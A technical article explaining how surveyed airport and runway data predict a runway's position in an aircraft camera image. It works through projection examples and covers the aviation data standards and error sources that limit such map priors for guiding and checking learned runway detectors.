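# Airport maps as a guide and a check for learned runway perception

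## How a map predicts where a runway appears in an image

Vision-based landing uses an onboard camera to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway during the approach. In most recent designs, a neural network takes an image from a forward-facing camera and outputs the pixels where the runway or its corners appear. Geometry then turns those pixels into a position in metres. Engineers want such a system mainly because it fails for different reasons from the aids that aircraft already use: the instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft with radio beams from transmitters on the airfield, and satellite navigation (GNSS), such as GPS. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues point out in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) that aircraft and vehicles on the ground can disturb the ILS signal, and that jamming or false signals can disrupt GNSS. A camera avoids both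 problems, but it works only when the runway is visible.

Runways don't move, and surveyors have measured their positions. Given a runway's coordinates and the camera's position and orientation, we can calculate which pixels the runway should occupy before examining the image. This prediction is called a map prior. It needs no training images, which makes it attractive to combine with a neural network that must learn from them.

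### What the network does, and why a new airport may defeat it

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage method from *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a report by the company Daedalean for the US Federal Aviation Administration. First, a detector draws a box around the runway. The system then crops the image to that box and locates either keypoints, typically the four corners, or the runway's outlines. Finally, a conventional calculation finds the camera's pose, which is its position and orientation. This is usually perspective-n-point (PnP), which derives a pose from image points with known positions in the world. The pose has six unknowns and the four corners give eight pixel coordinates, so two numbers are left over as a check, according to *Protection Levels for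 Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026).

Some networks predict the box and the corners in a single pass. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) proposes predicting the runway's edge lines, because corners leave the image late in the approach, and a calculation that relies on corners alone then has no spare measurements or fails.

A detector may also report several candidates. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps the candidate with the highest confidence score, if that score exceeds a threshold. This rule picks the most runway-like object in view, which at an airport with parallel runways may not be the runway where the aircraft is supposed to land. According to Bougacha and colleagues, 80% of commercial air traffic is at airports with two or more runways.

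The network depends on particular airports because training fits its weights to a set of images without forcing it to rely on features that all runways share. Painted markings follow a standard, but surface, surroundings, light and terrain differ from place to place. Collecting more flights over the same airports helps less than one would expect from the number of images. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) remark in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* that their real images of any one airport look much alike, since the aircraft photographs the same runways from nearly the same points.

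In their experiment, they trained a standard detector on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and tested it on 200 real images from eight airports absent from all the training data. It reached an average precision of 58.6 out of 100, a measure that rewards finding the runway with a closely fitting box. Adding 10,000 simulator images of 199 airports raised the score to between 63.7 and 67.5, depending on how they mixed the real and simulated images and whether the simulated set included night scenes. On real night images from the same eight airports, the detector trained only on real daytime images scored 15.2, while those trained on mixtures that included simulated night scenes scored 42 to 44.

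These figures fit the view that varied training data matters, but they do not isolate the effect of unfamiliar airports. Chigot and colleagues report no score for airports in the detector's training data, and the simulator added images and airports at the same time. The night result is the clearest, but it concerns lighting rather than location.

Developers can respond by narrowing what they claim. The case study in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) limits its detector to runways with distinctive markings in clear daylight, and validates it on five runways separate from the 22 used for training. Developers can also use a map, because the same projection formula holds at every airport and only the input data change.

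### The four inputs to a prediction

The prediction starts from the latitude, longitude and height of the runway's four corners, or of the middle of each end together with the runway's width and bearing. The relevant near end is the threshold, where the part of the runway usable for landing begins. The threshold may lie some way beyond the start of the pavement, so the map and the network must use the same one of these two lines. Airport data also contain errors, and a three-metre sideways error would move a threshold corner by four pixels in the example below.

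The prediction also needs the aircraft's pose, which is its position and orientation. GNSS gives position by timing signals from several satellites. Inertial navigation uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track rotation and acceleration from a known start. It supplies orientation and needs no outside signal, but its position error grows with time. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) expresses the pose relative to the runway, using the distance along the runway's extended centreline, a sideways path angle, a vertical path angle, yaw, pitch and roll. It measures the first three from the aiming point, a pair of painted rectangles 300 m beyond the threshold.

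If the pose comes from GNSS, the prediction is only as good as GNSS, the system the camera is meant to back up.

Camera calibration covers the optics (focal length, image centre, lens distortion) and the camera's position and angle on the aircraft. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calibrate even the virtual cameras in *PASS*, a simulator for precision approaches. They photograph a virtual checkerboard from many angles and adjust the parameters until the predicted squares match the observed ones, which gives a focal length of about 960 pixels and a mean mismatch of 0.54 pixels. Their reference camera sits half a metre ahead of the aircraft's reference point and points down by about 7°. Small errors remain after any calibration, and Klushyn and colleagues give them as one reason why the stated uncertainty was less accurate for their computed aircraft positions than for the corners in the image.

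Terrain is the last input, because projection alone places a runway in the image even when a hill stands in front of it. A terrain model permits a line-of-sight test. Let $h_c$ be the height of the camera, $h_p$ the height of the runway point, and $T(s)$ the height of the ground at a fraction $s$ of the way from one to the other. The ground hides the point if

$$T(s) > h_c + s\,(h_p - h_c) \quad \text{for some } 0 < s < 1.$$

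Such a test needs a terrain model whose heights match the runway data, but Bougacha and colleagues found that providers differ in their ground altitudes. They discarded image scenarios whose camera positions turned out to be inside a hillside.

### From latitude and longitude to a pixel

A pinhole camera is an idealised camera in which every ray of light passes through a single point. For a point at $X_c$ metres to the right of the camera, $Y_c$ metres below it and $Z_c$ metres ahead of it along the optical axis, the pixel position is

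$$u = c_x + f\,\frac{X_c}{Z_c}, \qquad v = c_y + f\,\frac{Y_c}{Z_c}.$$

Here $u$ counts pixels from the left edge of the image and $v$ from the top. The principal point $(c_x, c_y)$ is where the optical axis meets the image, usually close to its centre. The focal length $f$ is expressed in pixels, as the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. Dividing by $Z_c$ makes distant things appear smaller. A real lens distorts the image slightly, and the distortion terms of the calibration correct for that.

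The remaining step is to convert latitude and longitude to $X_c$, $Y_c$ and $Z_c$. To label runway corners in synthetic images, Ducoffe and colleagues use two matrices. An extrinsic matrix expresses each corner in the camera's axes, and an intrinsic matrix then applies the formula above.

Step one replaces angles on the globe with metres on local axes. Choose an origin near the runway with latitude $\varphi_0$, longitude $\lambda_0$ and height $h_0$. Over a few kilometres, a point at $(\varphi, \lambda, h)$ lies approximately

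$$E = \rho_E \cos\varphi_0\,(\lambda - \lambda_0), \qquad N = \rho_N\,(\varphi - \varphi_0), \qquad U = h - h_0$$

metres east, north and up from it, with the angles in radians. The two radii allow for the Earth's flattening:

$$\rho_E = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1 - e^2\sin^2\varphi_0}}, \qquad \rho_N = \frac{a\,(1 - e^2)}{(1 - e^2\sin^2\varphi_0)^{3/2}},$$

where $a = 6{,}378{,}137$ m is the equatorial radius and $e^2 = 0.00669438$ the squared eccentricity in WGS84, the reference system of GPS.

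Step two subtracts the camera's position and turns the axes to match the camera. Write $\Delta E$, $\Delta N$ and $\Delta U$ for the differences. For a level camera pointing along the bearing $\psi$,

$$X_c = \Delta E\cos\psi - \Delta N\sin\psi, \qquad Y_c = -\Delta U, \qquad Z_c = \Delta E\sin\psi + \Delta N\cos\psi.$$

Pitch and roll each add one more rotation of the same kind. Step three is the pinhole formula.

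In this example, the runway is 3,000 m long and 45 m wide and points due north at latitude 45°, with the origin at the middle of its threshold. The right-hand threshold corner is 0.000285° of longitude east of the centreline. A degree of longitude measures about 78,850 m at that latitude, so step one gives $E = 22.5$ m. The aircraft is 3,700 m short of the threshold, on a 3° path to the aiming point 300 m beyond the threshold, so its height is $4{,}000 \times \tan 3° \approx 210$ m. The camera is level, the ground is flat, the focal length is 5,000 pixels, and the image is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels with its principal point at (2,000, 1,500).

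| Corner | Local axes $E, N, U$ (m) | Camera axes $X_c, Y_c, Z_c$ (m) | Pixel $u, v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, left | −22.5, 0, 0 | −22.5, 209.6, 3,700 | 1,969.6, 1,783.3 |
| Threshold, right | 22.5, 0, 0 | 22.5, 209.6, 3,700 | 2,030.4, 1,783.3 |
| Far end, left | −22.5, 3,000, 0 | −22.5, 209.6, 6,700 | 1,983.2, 1,656.4 |
| Far end, right | 22.5, 3,000, 0 | 22.5, 209.6, 6,700 | 2,016.8, 1,656.4 |

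The threshold is about 61 pixels wide and the far end about 34. Three kilometres of runway takes up only about 127 pixels of image height because the camera looks along the surface at a shallow angle.

Assuming flat ground causes little error here. The Earth's curvature would lower the threshold in the image by about 1.5 pixels and the far end by about 2.6. Tilting the camera down by 7°, as in the simulator of Zhu and colleagues, would shift the whole shape to between 328 and 456 pixels above the image centre and leave its height within a pixel of 127. An error of one degree in the assumed pitch shifts the prediction by about 87 pixels, more than the runway's width in the image.

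The focal length in the example is realistic. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* works through a scenario with a 25 mm lens and 3.4-micrometre pixels, which gives a focal length of about 7,350 pixels. With the simulator's focal length of 960 pixels, the runway in the example would shrink to 12 pixels across at the threshold and 24 pixels in height, and a one-pixel error would matter five times as much.

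The line-of-sight test should rarely change anything on a straight final approach. Halfway to the threshold, the line of sight to it passes 105 m above runway level and the flight path is at 113 m, so a ridge high enough to hide the threshold would come within eight metres of the aircraft's path. The test matters more on approaches that curve around high ground. With this level camera, the threshold corners leave the bottom of the image about 64 m before the aircraft reaches them.

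### Three uses of the same map

One use of the prediction is to limit the search. The predicted runway covers less than 0.1% of the example image. Even with a margin of 200 pixels on every side, an arbitrary figure for illustration, the system needs to consider only 2% of the image. The region where it accepts detections is called a search gate. A gate excludes roads, rivers and other airports' runways without further training, and it can separate parallel runways if it is narrow enough.

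A map can also supply measurements that a single camera cannot make. Multiplying $X_c$, $Y_c$ and $Z_c$ by the same number does not move the pixel, so a 45 m wide runway at 3,700 m looks the same in one image as a 60 m wide runway, proportionally longer, at 4,933 m. If the width $W$ is known and the threshold spans $w$ pixels, the distance to the threshold is $fW/w$. For the 45 m runway, $w$ is 61 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the distance by about 60 m. If the corner positions are also known, PnP can place the camera in the map's coordinates.

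The system can also use the map to cross-check the network's answer. It projects the stored corners into the image and compares them with the corners that the network found. If the two sets are too far apart, the system rejects the answer or alerts the crew.

If the map sets the search gate, it cannot also serve as independent evidence in the cross-check. Suppose the system accepts only detections within 200 pixels of the predicted position. Every accepted detection will then agree with the map to within 200 pixels, whether the map is right or wrong, so that agreement is not evidence that the map is correct. At 3,700 m, 200 pixels correspond to 148 m on the ground. If the stored coordinates were 100 m to one side, the gate would extend 248 m from the true centreline on that side, far enough to include a parallel taxiway at many airports. A detector that mistook the taxiway for the runway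 would then appear to agree with the map. An empty gate, a detection near the gate's edge, or a detection with the wrong proportions would still be a warning. A detector that searches the whole image without the gate would provide a fairer comparison.

The same difficulty arises when the map supplies measurements. If every stored corner is 20 m too far east, PnP also places the aircraft 20 m too far east. The residuals, which are the differences between the detected corners and the corners predicted from the computed pose, do not change. Only a position from a source that does not use those coordinates can reveal the error.

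*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses one runway model both to guide a neural network and to check its estimate. From the runway's known dimensions and the camera's parameters, the system computes every runway image that could arise from each small region of aircraft positions and pitch angles. It uses those images to filter other objects out of the picture, and the regions that match give a bound on where the aircraft can be. If the network's estimate falls outside the bound, the system replaces it with the bound's centre. This check doesn't protect against a wrong runway width, because that error would corrupt both the filter and the bound.

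Zhu and colleagues let users of their simulator test for such errors by shifting the stored runway without moving the rendered one. They call this a map prior fault. Users can then score a landing algorithm against the simulator's true camera pose, which the algorithm is never given.

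## The standards for airport maps, runway coordinates and terrain

The worked example assumed that the runway's corner coordinates were exact. In practice, a surveyor measures the coordinates, a state publishes them, and a data supplier packs them into a file for the aircraft. The standards for this work limit how accurate a map prior can be and which parts of a runway it can include.

The fullest record of a runway is in an airport mapping database, a georeferenced file that holds an airport's runways, taxiways and other features as points, lines and polygons with attributes. Two aviation standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish the requirements for its contents. RTCA's *User Requirements for Aerodrome Mapping Information* (2015) is DO-272D, dated 22 September. EUROCAE's *User Requirement for Aerodrome Mapping Information* (2015) is ED-99D, which followed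 in October. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, treats the two as equivalent. Both are still current, and EUROCAE's *WG-44* page, which covers the responsible working group, gives June 2029 as the target date for a successor.

### What an airport map records about a runway

EUROCONTROL's (2013) guidelines for converting ED-99 data to another format cover 40 feature types. Polygons describe the runway's main surface, its shoulders, each painted marking and any displaced area, which is the pavement between the runway's physical start and a threshold set farther along. The threshold is a point and the centreline is a line. Every feature has attributes for horizontal and vertical accuracy, resolution, integrity, source and revision date. The threshold's other attributes include bearing, slope and landing distance.

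The edition of the standard matters when matching a map to an image. ED-99B added surface lighting in 2009. ED-99C added a code for the type of marking in 2011, so that software can distinguish the runway number from the threshold stripes or the aiming point. Older files contain the same polygons without that code.

EUROCONTROL gives an encoded example of an aiming-point marking on a runway designated 06/24. Its four corners, converted to metres, form a rectangle 45 m long and 6 m wide. The coordinates have a resolution of eight decimal places of a degree, or about a millimetre on the ground, but their stated horizontal accuracy is 1 m. On the example approach, with the aircraft 3,700 m from the threshold, the rectangle would appear about 7.5 pixels wide and 3 pixels high, and a one-metre sideways error would move it by little more than one pixel.

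Capture rules state how to draw each feature. EUROCONTROL's *Supporting material for ICAO Aerodrome Mapping Data Sets* defines the painted centreline as a line along the middle of the runway from one threshold to the other, stopping short of any displaced area. This line gives the direction of the paint but not the position of each dash. Consistency rules state that a marking should lie within a runway surface, a shoulder should adjoin the surface it borders, and each marking must include the name of its runway. These rules can reveal a marking that lies outside its runway, but not a runway that is misplaced as a whole, because its parts are still in the right positions relative to each other.

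### How accurate a published threshold must be

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets requirements for the data that states publish. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/938* (2022) incorporates ICAO's data catalogue into EU law. The Civil Aviation Authority of Malaysia (CAAM) uses the same values for runway length and width in its *Appendix 25 Aeronautical Data Catalogue* (2024). These values apply to the data a state publishes, and DO-272 has separate quality requirements for the database that a supplier then builds.

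| Property | Accuracy | Integrity class | Resolution when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold position | 1 m | Critical | 1/100 second of arc |
| Threshold elevation, precision approach | 0.25 m | Critical | 0.1 m or 0.1 ft |
| Threshold elevation, non-precision approach | 0.5 m | Essential | 1 m or 1 ft |
| Runway length | 1 m | Critical | 1 m or 1 ft |
| Runway width | 1 m | Essential | 1 m or 1 ft |
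| True bearing | 0.01° | Routine | 0.01° |
| Distance of a displaced threshold from the runway's end | 1 m | Routine | None given |
| Shoulder width | 1 m | Essential | 1 m or 1 ft |
| Outlines of markings and shoulders; positions of lights | None given | None given | None given |

An accuracy figure means little without a probability. Guidance for surveyors from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls for accuracy figures to state the size of the deviation, the point from which to measure it, and the chance that the true deviation is smaller. ICAO's convention for aeronautical data is a 95% probability. If surveys only just met the one-metre requirement, one threshold in twenty would be more than a metre out, and an engineer sizing a search gate has to allow for these larger errors.

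The integrity classes rank data by the consequences of using a corrupted value. Using corrupted critical data has a high probability of putting the flight at severe risk, with the potential for catastrophe. That probability is low for essential data and very low for routine data. The class determines how strictly organisations must guard the value against loss or alteration after the survey. Data integrity means only that the value has not been lost or altered since then, so a value that was wrong when surveyed can still have integrity.

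These classes reflect how pilots and flight computers use the numbers, and a camera system may use them differently. Runway width is classed only as "essential", and the catalogue defines it as a declared figure for performance calculations. But a camera system that calculates distance from the runway's apparent width needs an accurate figure for the actual width. A one-metre error in a 45 m width changes the calculated distance by 2.2%, or 82 m at 3,700 m.

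### One threshold coordinate from survey to aircraft

A surveyor measures the middle of the example runway's threshold, at latitude 45°, relative to a control point, a permanent marker with known coordinates. Under the procedure in the FAA's *General Guidance and Specifications for Submission of Aeronautical Surveys to NGS* (2006), US survey data go to the FAA, which forwards them to the National Geodetic Survey for quality control. At that stage, someone can still compare the coordinate with the ground.

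The airport then supplies the value to the state's aeronautical information service. ICAO's *Aeronautical Data Catalogue* presentation describes the catalogue as a reference for the formal arrangements between the airport and the service. Uganda CAA's *Aeronautical Data Quality Requirements* (2022) gives airport operators guidance on accuracy, resolution and integrity, intended to eliminate corruption of data as it passes along the chain.

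The service publishes the coordinate in the aeronautical information publication, the state's official reference on its airports and airspace. Rounding to a hundredth of a second of latitude adds an error of at most 0.15 m. The catalogue permits rounding to a whole second on charts, which can add an error of up to 15 m north or south and 11 m east or west. A developer who copied the example threshold from a chart could misplace it sideways by 15 pixels.

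A data supplier collects such publications from many states and turns them into databases. The standard for this processing was for years DO-200B/ED-76A. EUROCAE replaced its version with ED-76B, EUROCAE's *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024), and issued a corrected text that December. RTCA's counterpart is DO-200C. The controls follow the data through the supplier's work:

- On receipt, the supplier checks that the data came from the expected source and arrived complete and unaltered.
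- When it merges and converts the data, it checks that the output still matches the input, and it keeps records that link each value to its source.
- When it formats the file for particular equipment, it checks the result against the quality requirements agreed for that use.
- On distribution, it adds a checksum, a number computed from the file's contents, so that the receiving equipment can detect an alteration.

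Traceability and checksums don't correct errors in the original survey. Suppose the surveyor's coordinate for this threshold is 20 m too far east. The supplier can trace it to its source, show that no digit has changed, and deliver it with a valid checksum, but the threshold will still be 27 pixels out of place at 3,700 m.

Plausibility checks may reveal a misplaced threshold. If one threshold is 20 m too far east and the opposite one is correct, the distance between them changes by only 7 cm, so comparing it with the published length would not reveal the error. The bearing from one to the other changes by 0.38°, which is 38 times the catalogue's tolerance. Comparing it with the published bearing would therefore reveal the error, but only if the published bearing comes from an independent measurement. If both thresholds are 20 m too far east, neither check reveals the error.

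Regulators approve the supplier's process without resurveying the runways in its database. The FAA evaluates the process under Advisory Circular 20-153 and Order 8110.55, and issues a letter of acceptance. In the EU, Regulation 2017/373 provides for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to certify data suppliers. Both systems distinguish suppliers of general-purpose databases (type 1) from those that also establish compatibility with particular aircraft equipment (type 2).

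Other standards cover how to structure and encode the data. ED-119C, the European counterpart of DO-291C, defines how to structure airport, terrain and obstacle data without imposing a physical format. EUROCAE (2015) describes it as an intermediate level between the content requirements and an actual exchange file. ARINC 816, whose current version is ARINC's *Embedded Interchange Format for Airport Mapping Database* (2016), is an open encoding for databases loaded into airborne systems. It leaves the interpretation of the data to each application.

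Conversion can also remove information that a perception system would need. AIXM 5.1, a common exchange format for aeronautical information, makes every feature and property optional, so a valid file may contain no runway markings. EUROCONTROL's coding example for the aiming point keeps the polygon but omits its resolution and integrity attributes, because they need an extension to the format.

### The much thinner ARINC 424 record

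Most aircraft computers that navigate by stored runways use a navigation database instead of a full airport map. RTCA's *User Requirements for Navigation Data* (2018) covers runways, routes, procedures and landing aids, but not terrain or obstacles. EUROCAE (2025) has since announced an updated European version, ED-77B. ARINC 424, first published in 1975, is the usual format for preparing these databases. Each record has 132 characters and describes one item.

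A runway record covers one landing direction. It gives the threshold's latitude, longitude and elevation, the runway's length, width and magnetic bearing, and any displacement of the threshold. This is enough to draw the runway as a rectangle. The table shows what else a camera might have used.

| Visible feature | Airport map (DO-272/ED-99) | ARINC 424 runway record |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Point with attributes | Point with attributes |
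| Pavement edges | Polygon | Calculated from length and width |
| Shoulders | Polygon with surface type | Absent |
| Painted markings | Polygons, with type since ED-99C | Absent |
| Lights | Surface lighting features since ED-99B | Absent |
| Pavement before a displaced threshold | Polygon | Distance only |

Software calculates the runway's corners from the record by moving half the runway's width to each side of the threshold, at right angles to the runway. This requires the runway's true direction, but the record gives a magnetic bearing. The catalogue requires magnetic variation, the angle between true and magnetic north, to an accuracy of only one degree. An error of one degree would shift the far end of the 3,000 m runway sideways by 52 m, or 39 pixels in the example image, where the far end is 34 pixels wide.

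Software can find a runway's direction without the magnetic bearing by drawing a line between the thresholds given in the records for its two opposite directions. If the far threshold is displaced, the pavement continues beyond it, and the software must add the length of that extra pavement before it predicts the far corners.

### Height above the ellipsoid taken for height above sea level

Latitude and longitude identify a location only within a reference system, and the aviation standard is WGS84. In older national systems, the same latitude and longitude refer to a different point on the ground, often more than 100 m away. A sideways shift of 100 m would move the example threshold by 135 pixels. The map standard's feature for survey control points therefore records the horizontal and vertical references used.

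Heights are easier to confuse, because two conventions are in everyday use. GNSS natively measures height above the ellipsoid, the smooth mathematical surface that WGS84 uses for the shape of the Earth. Published runway elevations are heights above mean sea level, which follows the geoid, a less regular surface determined by gravity. The two are related by

$$h = H + N,$$

where $h$ is height above the ellipsoid, $H$ is elevation above mean sea level, and $N$ is the geoid undulation, the height of the geoid above the ellipsoid. Across the world $N$ runs from roughly −105 m to +85 m.

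Suppose $N$ is 50 m at the example airport and the threshold's elevation is 300 m, so that its height above the ellipsoid is 350 m. The software takes the aircraft's height from GNSS but reads the runway's 300 m as a height above the ellipsoid. It then places the runway 50 m too low. The aircraft appears to be 260 m above the runway instead of 210 m, and the predicted threshold moves down the image by

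$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 50}{3{,}700} \approx 68 \text{ pixels}.$$

The far end moves by only 37 pixels because it is farther away. The predicted runway's height grows from 127 to 157 pixels while its width stays the same. This change of shape distinguishes the mistake from a pitch error, which would shift the runway without stretching it.

If PnP uses the same mistaken heights, it places the aircraft 50 m too low in the ellipsoid system but at the correct height above the runway. Guidance relative to the runway would still work, but the estimated height would differ from the GNSS height by 50 m.

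The catalogue allows for the conversion by requiring the undulation at each threshold to the same accuracy as the elevation, 0.25 m for precision approaches. The risk comes from files that follow different conventions. Thresholds in ED-99A already had attributes for undulation and ellipsoidal height, and ED-99C added elevation. EUROCONTROL notes that AIXM has no direct equivalent for ellipsoidal height and that software must calculate it. FAA's *Airports Surveying* guidance lists questions that show its system required ellipsoid heights for runway profiles. Two official files could therefore both be right and still give heights 50 m apart for the same threshold.

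### Terrain models and the line of sight

RTCA's *User Requirements for Terrain and Obstacle Data* (DO-276C, 2015) and its European equivalent, ED-98C, are the standards for data on the ground and the obstacles on it. A terrain model stores ground heights on a regular grid, and software interpolates between them to get the function $T(s)$ in the line-of-sight test.

This test needs more accurate terrain heights closer to the runway. On the example approach, the line of sight starts 210 m above runway level and descends to zero at the threshold, so near the threshold even a small height error can put the modelled ground above the line of sight. ICAO requires terrain data for a state's whole territory to have a vertical accuracy of 30 m. Ground modelled 30 m too high would appear to block the view over the last 530 m before the threshold. Around airports ICAO requires 3 m, and an error of that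 size would affect only the last 53 m. A practical test would have to ignore the ground close to the runway or allow a margin for height error.

Mixing height references is a more serious error. If the terrain heights are relative to the ellipsoid and everything else is relative to sea level, the same 50 m undulation raises flat ground above the line of sight over the last 880 m, and the test would report a visible runway as hidden. Bougacha and colleagues found that terrain providers disagree about ground altitude, which is a reason to check the terrain model against the threshold elevation before using it. At a runway on level ground, the model's height and the threshold elevation should nearly match.

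### What a camera needs and the standards leave open

These standards were written mainly for people looking at maps. RTCA lists surface movement, training, charting and planning as the uses of an airport mapping database. SKYbrary's *Airport Mapping Database (AMDB)* (2022), an aviation safety article, says that most applications are on board, such as the tablets known as electronic flight bags, and serve mainly to improve the user's awareness of the situation. *Embedded formats for airport mapping databases* (Pschierer and Schiefele, 2008) evaluates ARINC 816 in a prototype, concentrating on data elements for placing labels automatically on the map. EUROCAE describes the requirements in ED-99D as "not all-inclusive".

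The catalogue's accuracy values fit this history. It requires 0.5 m for the painted lines that guide an aircraft along a taxiway or off the runway, tighter than the 1 m for a threshold. It sets no value for the markings on the runway itself, which are the most visible to a landing camera. A supplier may still survey these markings well and record the accuracy in the database, as in EUROCONTROL's aiming-point example, but a developer cannot assume that every airport's markings meet the same standard.

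Where the runway and its shoulders are both asphalt, the strongest edge in the image may be the outer edge of the shoulder rather than the edge of the runway. A 45 m runway with a 7.5 m shoulder on each side has 60 m of pavement. If the network marks the outer edges of the shoulders and the software assumes a width of 45 m, the software will compute a distance of 2,775 m when the true distance is 3,700 m. Neither the airport map format nor ARINC 424 specifies which edge a network should learn to find. An airport map holds both outlines, so a developer can choose the one that matches the training labels, but an ARINC 424 record gives only the declared width.

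The map also records little about appearance. It records whether a surface is asphalt or concrete and whether it has grooves. EUROCONTROL's attributes for a runway marking do not include its colour, wear or contrast with the pavement, or the tyre rubber that may cover it. A pilot using a moving map does not need these details, but they affect whether a network can detect the marking.

The standards describe the runway's height profile in more detail than the example, which treats the runway as a flat rectangle. ED-99C introduced points along the centreline, and the catalogue requires their elevations to 0.25 m. A 3,000 m runway that rises steadily by 1% is 30 m higher at its far end, which moves that end up by 22 pixels in the example image. The two threshold elevations are enough to correct for a steady slope, and the intermediate points also capture a hump or a dip.

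Separate accuracy figures for each point do not show how the errors are related. Runway corners calculated from two thresholds and one width share most of their errors. A sideways shift shared by all four corners does not average out or increase the residuals, as independent errors would. An engineer who treated the corners as independent measurements would therefore claim a more accurate position than the map supports.

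## Searching for the runway where the navigation database puts it

A one-metre error in the published threshold position shifts the runway by little more than a pixel in the example image, while a half-degree error in the aircraft's heading shifts it by 44 pixels. A system that searches only where the map predicts the runway must therefore size its search region mainly from navigation errors.

### Projecting the runway, then looking for its edges

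*Infrared-Inertial Navigation for Commercial Aircraft Precision Landing in Low Visibility* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) describes a search with a coarse stage and a fine stage. They designed it for fog, so it uses a short-wave infrared camera. An inertial navigation unit, a barometer and a radio altimeter supply the other measurements.

In the coarse stage, software uses the estimated pose to project the surveyed runway into the image, as in the worked example. It then calculates how far pose errors could move the projection and marks a region that should contain the runway at a chosen confidence level. A higher confidence level gives a larger region.

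In the fine stage, a conventional line detector finds short straight segments inside the region. Infrared images have low resolution and little texture, so a runway edge often breaks into several segments. The software keeps a segment if it lies close to one of the four predicted edges and within 3° of that edge's direction. Zhang and colleagues set the distance limit at two standard deviations of the predicted pixel error. A narrower band could miss the edge, and a wider one would let in more lines from other objects. The software then fits one line to the segments kept for each edge, giving more weight to long, wide ones.

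They collected flight data with a Y-12F aircraft at Pucheng in China and tested the method on one landing in fog, from 500 feet down to 47 feet. The search region took up less than 25% of the image. The method's errors in position, velocity and orientation were smaller than those of three alternatives, including GPS combined with inertial navigation. They measured these errors against inertial navigation combined with GPS corrected by a ground station.

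The method has no trained network, so it does not depend on a set of training airports. But one landing at an airport the team had surveyed accurately is weak evidence that the method's settings would work elsewhere.

### From pose errors to a gate in pixels

To calculate the size of a gate, we need to know how far each pose error moves the prediction. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that gives this, in pixels per metre or per radian. The pose covariance $P$ is a matrix that holds the variance of each pose error and shows which errors tend to occur together. If the detector's errors are independent of the pose errors, the difference between the detected and predicted positions has covariance

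$$S = JPJ^{\mathsf T} + R,$$

where $R$ is the covariance of the detector's own error. This is a first-order approximation, which works well for small errors.

For a point on the centreline of the example runway, seen by the level, north-facing camera, the Jacobian gives

$$\delta u = -\frac{f}{Z_c}\,\delta E - f\,\delta\psi + \frac{fY_c}{Z_c}\,\delta\phi,$$

$$\delta v = \frac{f}{Z_c}\,\delta U + \frac{fY_c}{Z_c^2}\,\delta N + f\left(1 + \frac{Y_c^2}{Z_c^2}\right)\delta\theta.$$

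Here $\delta E$, $\delta N$ and $\delta U$ are errors in the camera's position east, north and up, and $\delta\psi$, $\delta\theta$ and $\delta\phi$ are errors in heading, pitch and roll, in radians. The table applies these formulas to the middle of the threshold.

| Pose error | Direction of shift | Pixels at 3,700 m | Pixels at 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m sideways | Horizontal | 14 | 100 |
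| 0.5° in heading | Horizontal | 44 | 44 |
| 0.5° in roll | Horizontal | 2 | 4 |
| 10 m in height | Vertical | 14 | 100 |
| 10 m along the runway | Vertical | 1 | 8 |
| 0.5° in pitch | Vertical | 44 | 44 |

The effect of a sideways error grows as the aircraft approaches, while the effect of a heading error stays the same. The two effects are equal at about 1,150 m. Farther out, a more accurate heading reference narrows the gate more than a more accurate position does.

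Suppose that 10 m sideways and 0.5° in heading are each one standard deviation, and that the two errors are independent. At 3,700 m, their combined standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{13.5^2 + 43.6^2} \approx 45.7 \text{ pixels},$$

so a three-sigma gate extends about 137 pixels to each side. At 500 m it extends about 327 pixels.

The detector's own error has little effect on the size of the gate, which would stay at 137 pixels even if that error were two pixels. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports uncertainty estimates with sub-pixel precision on runway images. The network of Klushyn and colleagues outputs a covariance for each corner, which an engineer could use directly as $R$.

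The Mahalanobis distance $d$ turns the gate into a test that covers both image directions. For a detected position $z$ and a predicted position $\hat z$,

$$d^2 = (z - \hat z)^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} (z - \hat z).$$

In one dimension, $d$ is the number of standard deviations between the two. The system accepts a detection if $d^2$ is below a limit. With normally distributed errors, a limit of 9.21 accepts 99% of correct detections of a single point.

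The prediction must also use the pose at the moment of exposure. In the flight tests that Hiba, Gáti and Manecy (2021) report in *Optical Navigation Sensor for Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft during Final Approach*, image processing took about 60 milliseconds. If the example aircraft were turning at 2° per second, using the pose from the end of that delay would shift the prediction by about 10 pixels.

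### Telling two parallel runways apart

If a second runway of the same size lies 230 m to the right of the first, with the two thresholds level, its threshold appears 311 pixels to the right of the first one at 3,700 m. Even if the prediction is wrong by the full 137 pixels in that direction, the second threshold is still 174 pixels from the predicted position and outside the gate.

If the standard deviation of the heading error is 1°, the gate grows to about 265 pixels on each side. The second threshold then falls inside the gate whenever the prediction is more than 46 pixels too far right, which happens about 30% of the time. If the detector finds only the second runway, the system accepts that runway in all those cases. If the detector finds both and the system chooses the one closer to the prediction, the system chooses wrongly about 4% of the time.

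Understating the heading error is more dangerous. Suppose the gate still assumes an error of 0.5°, but the heading is wrong by 2°, which moves the prediction 175 pixels towards the second runway. The correct threshold is now outside the gate, and the wrong one is just inside it, 136 pixels from the prediction.

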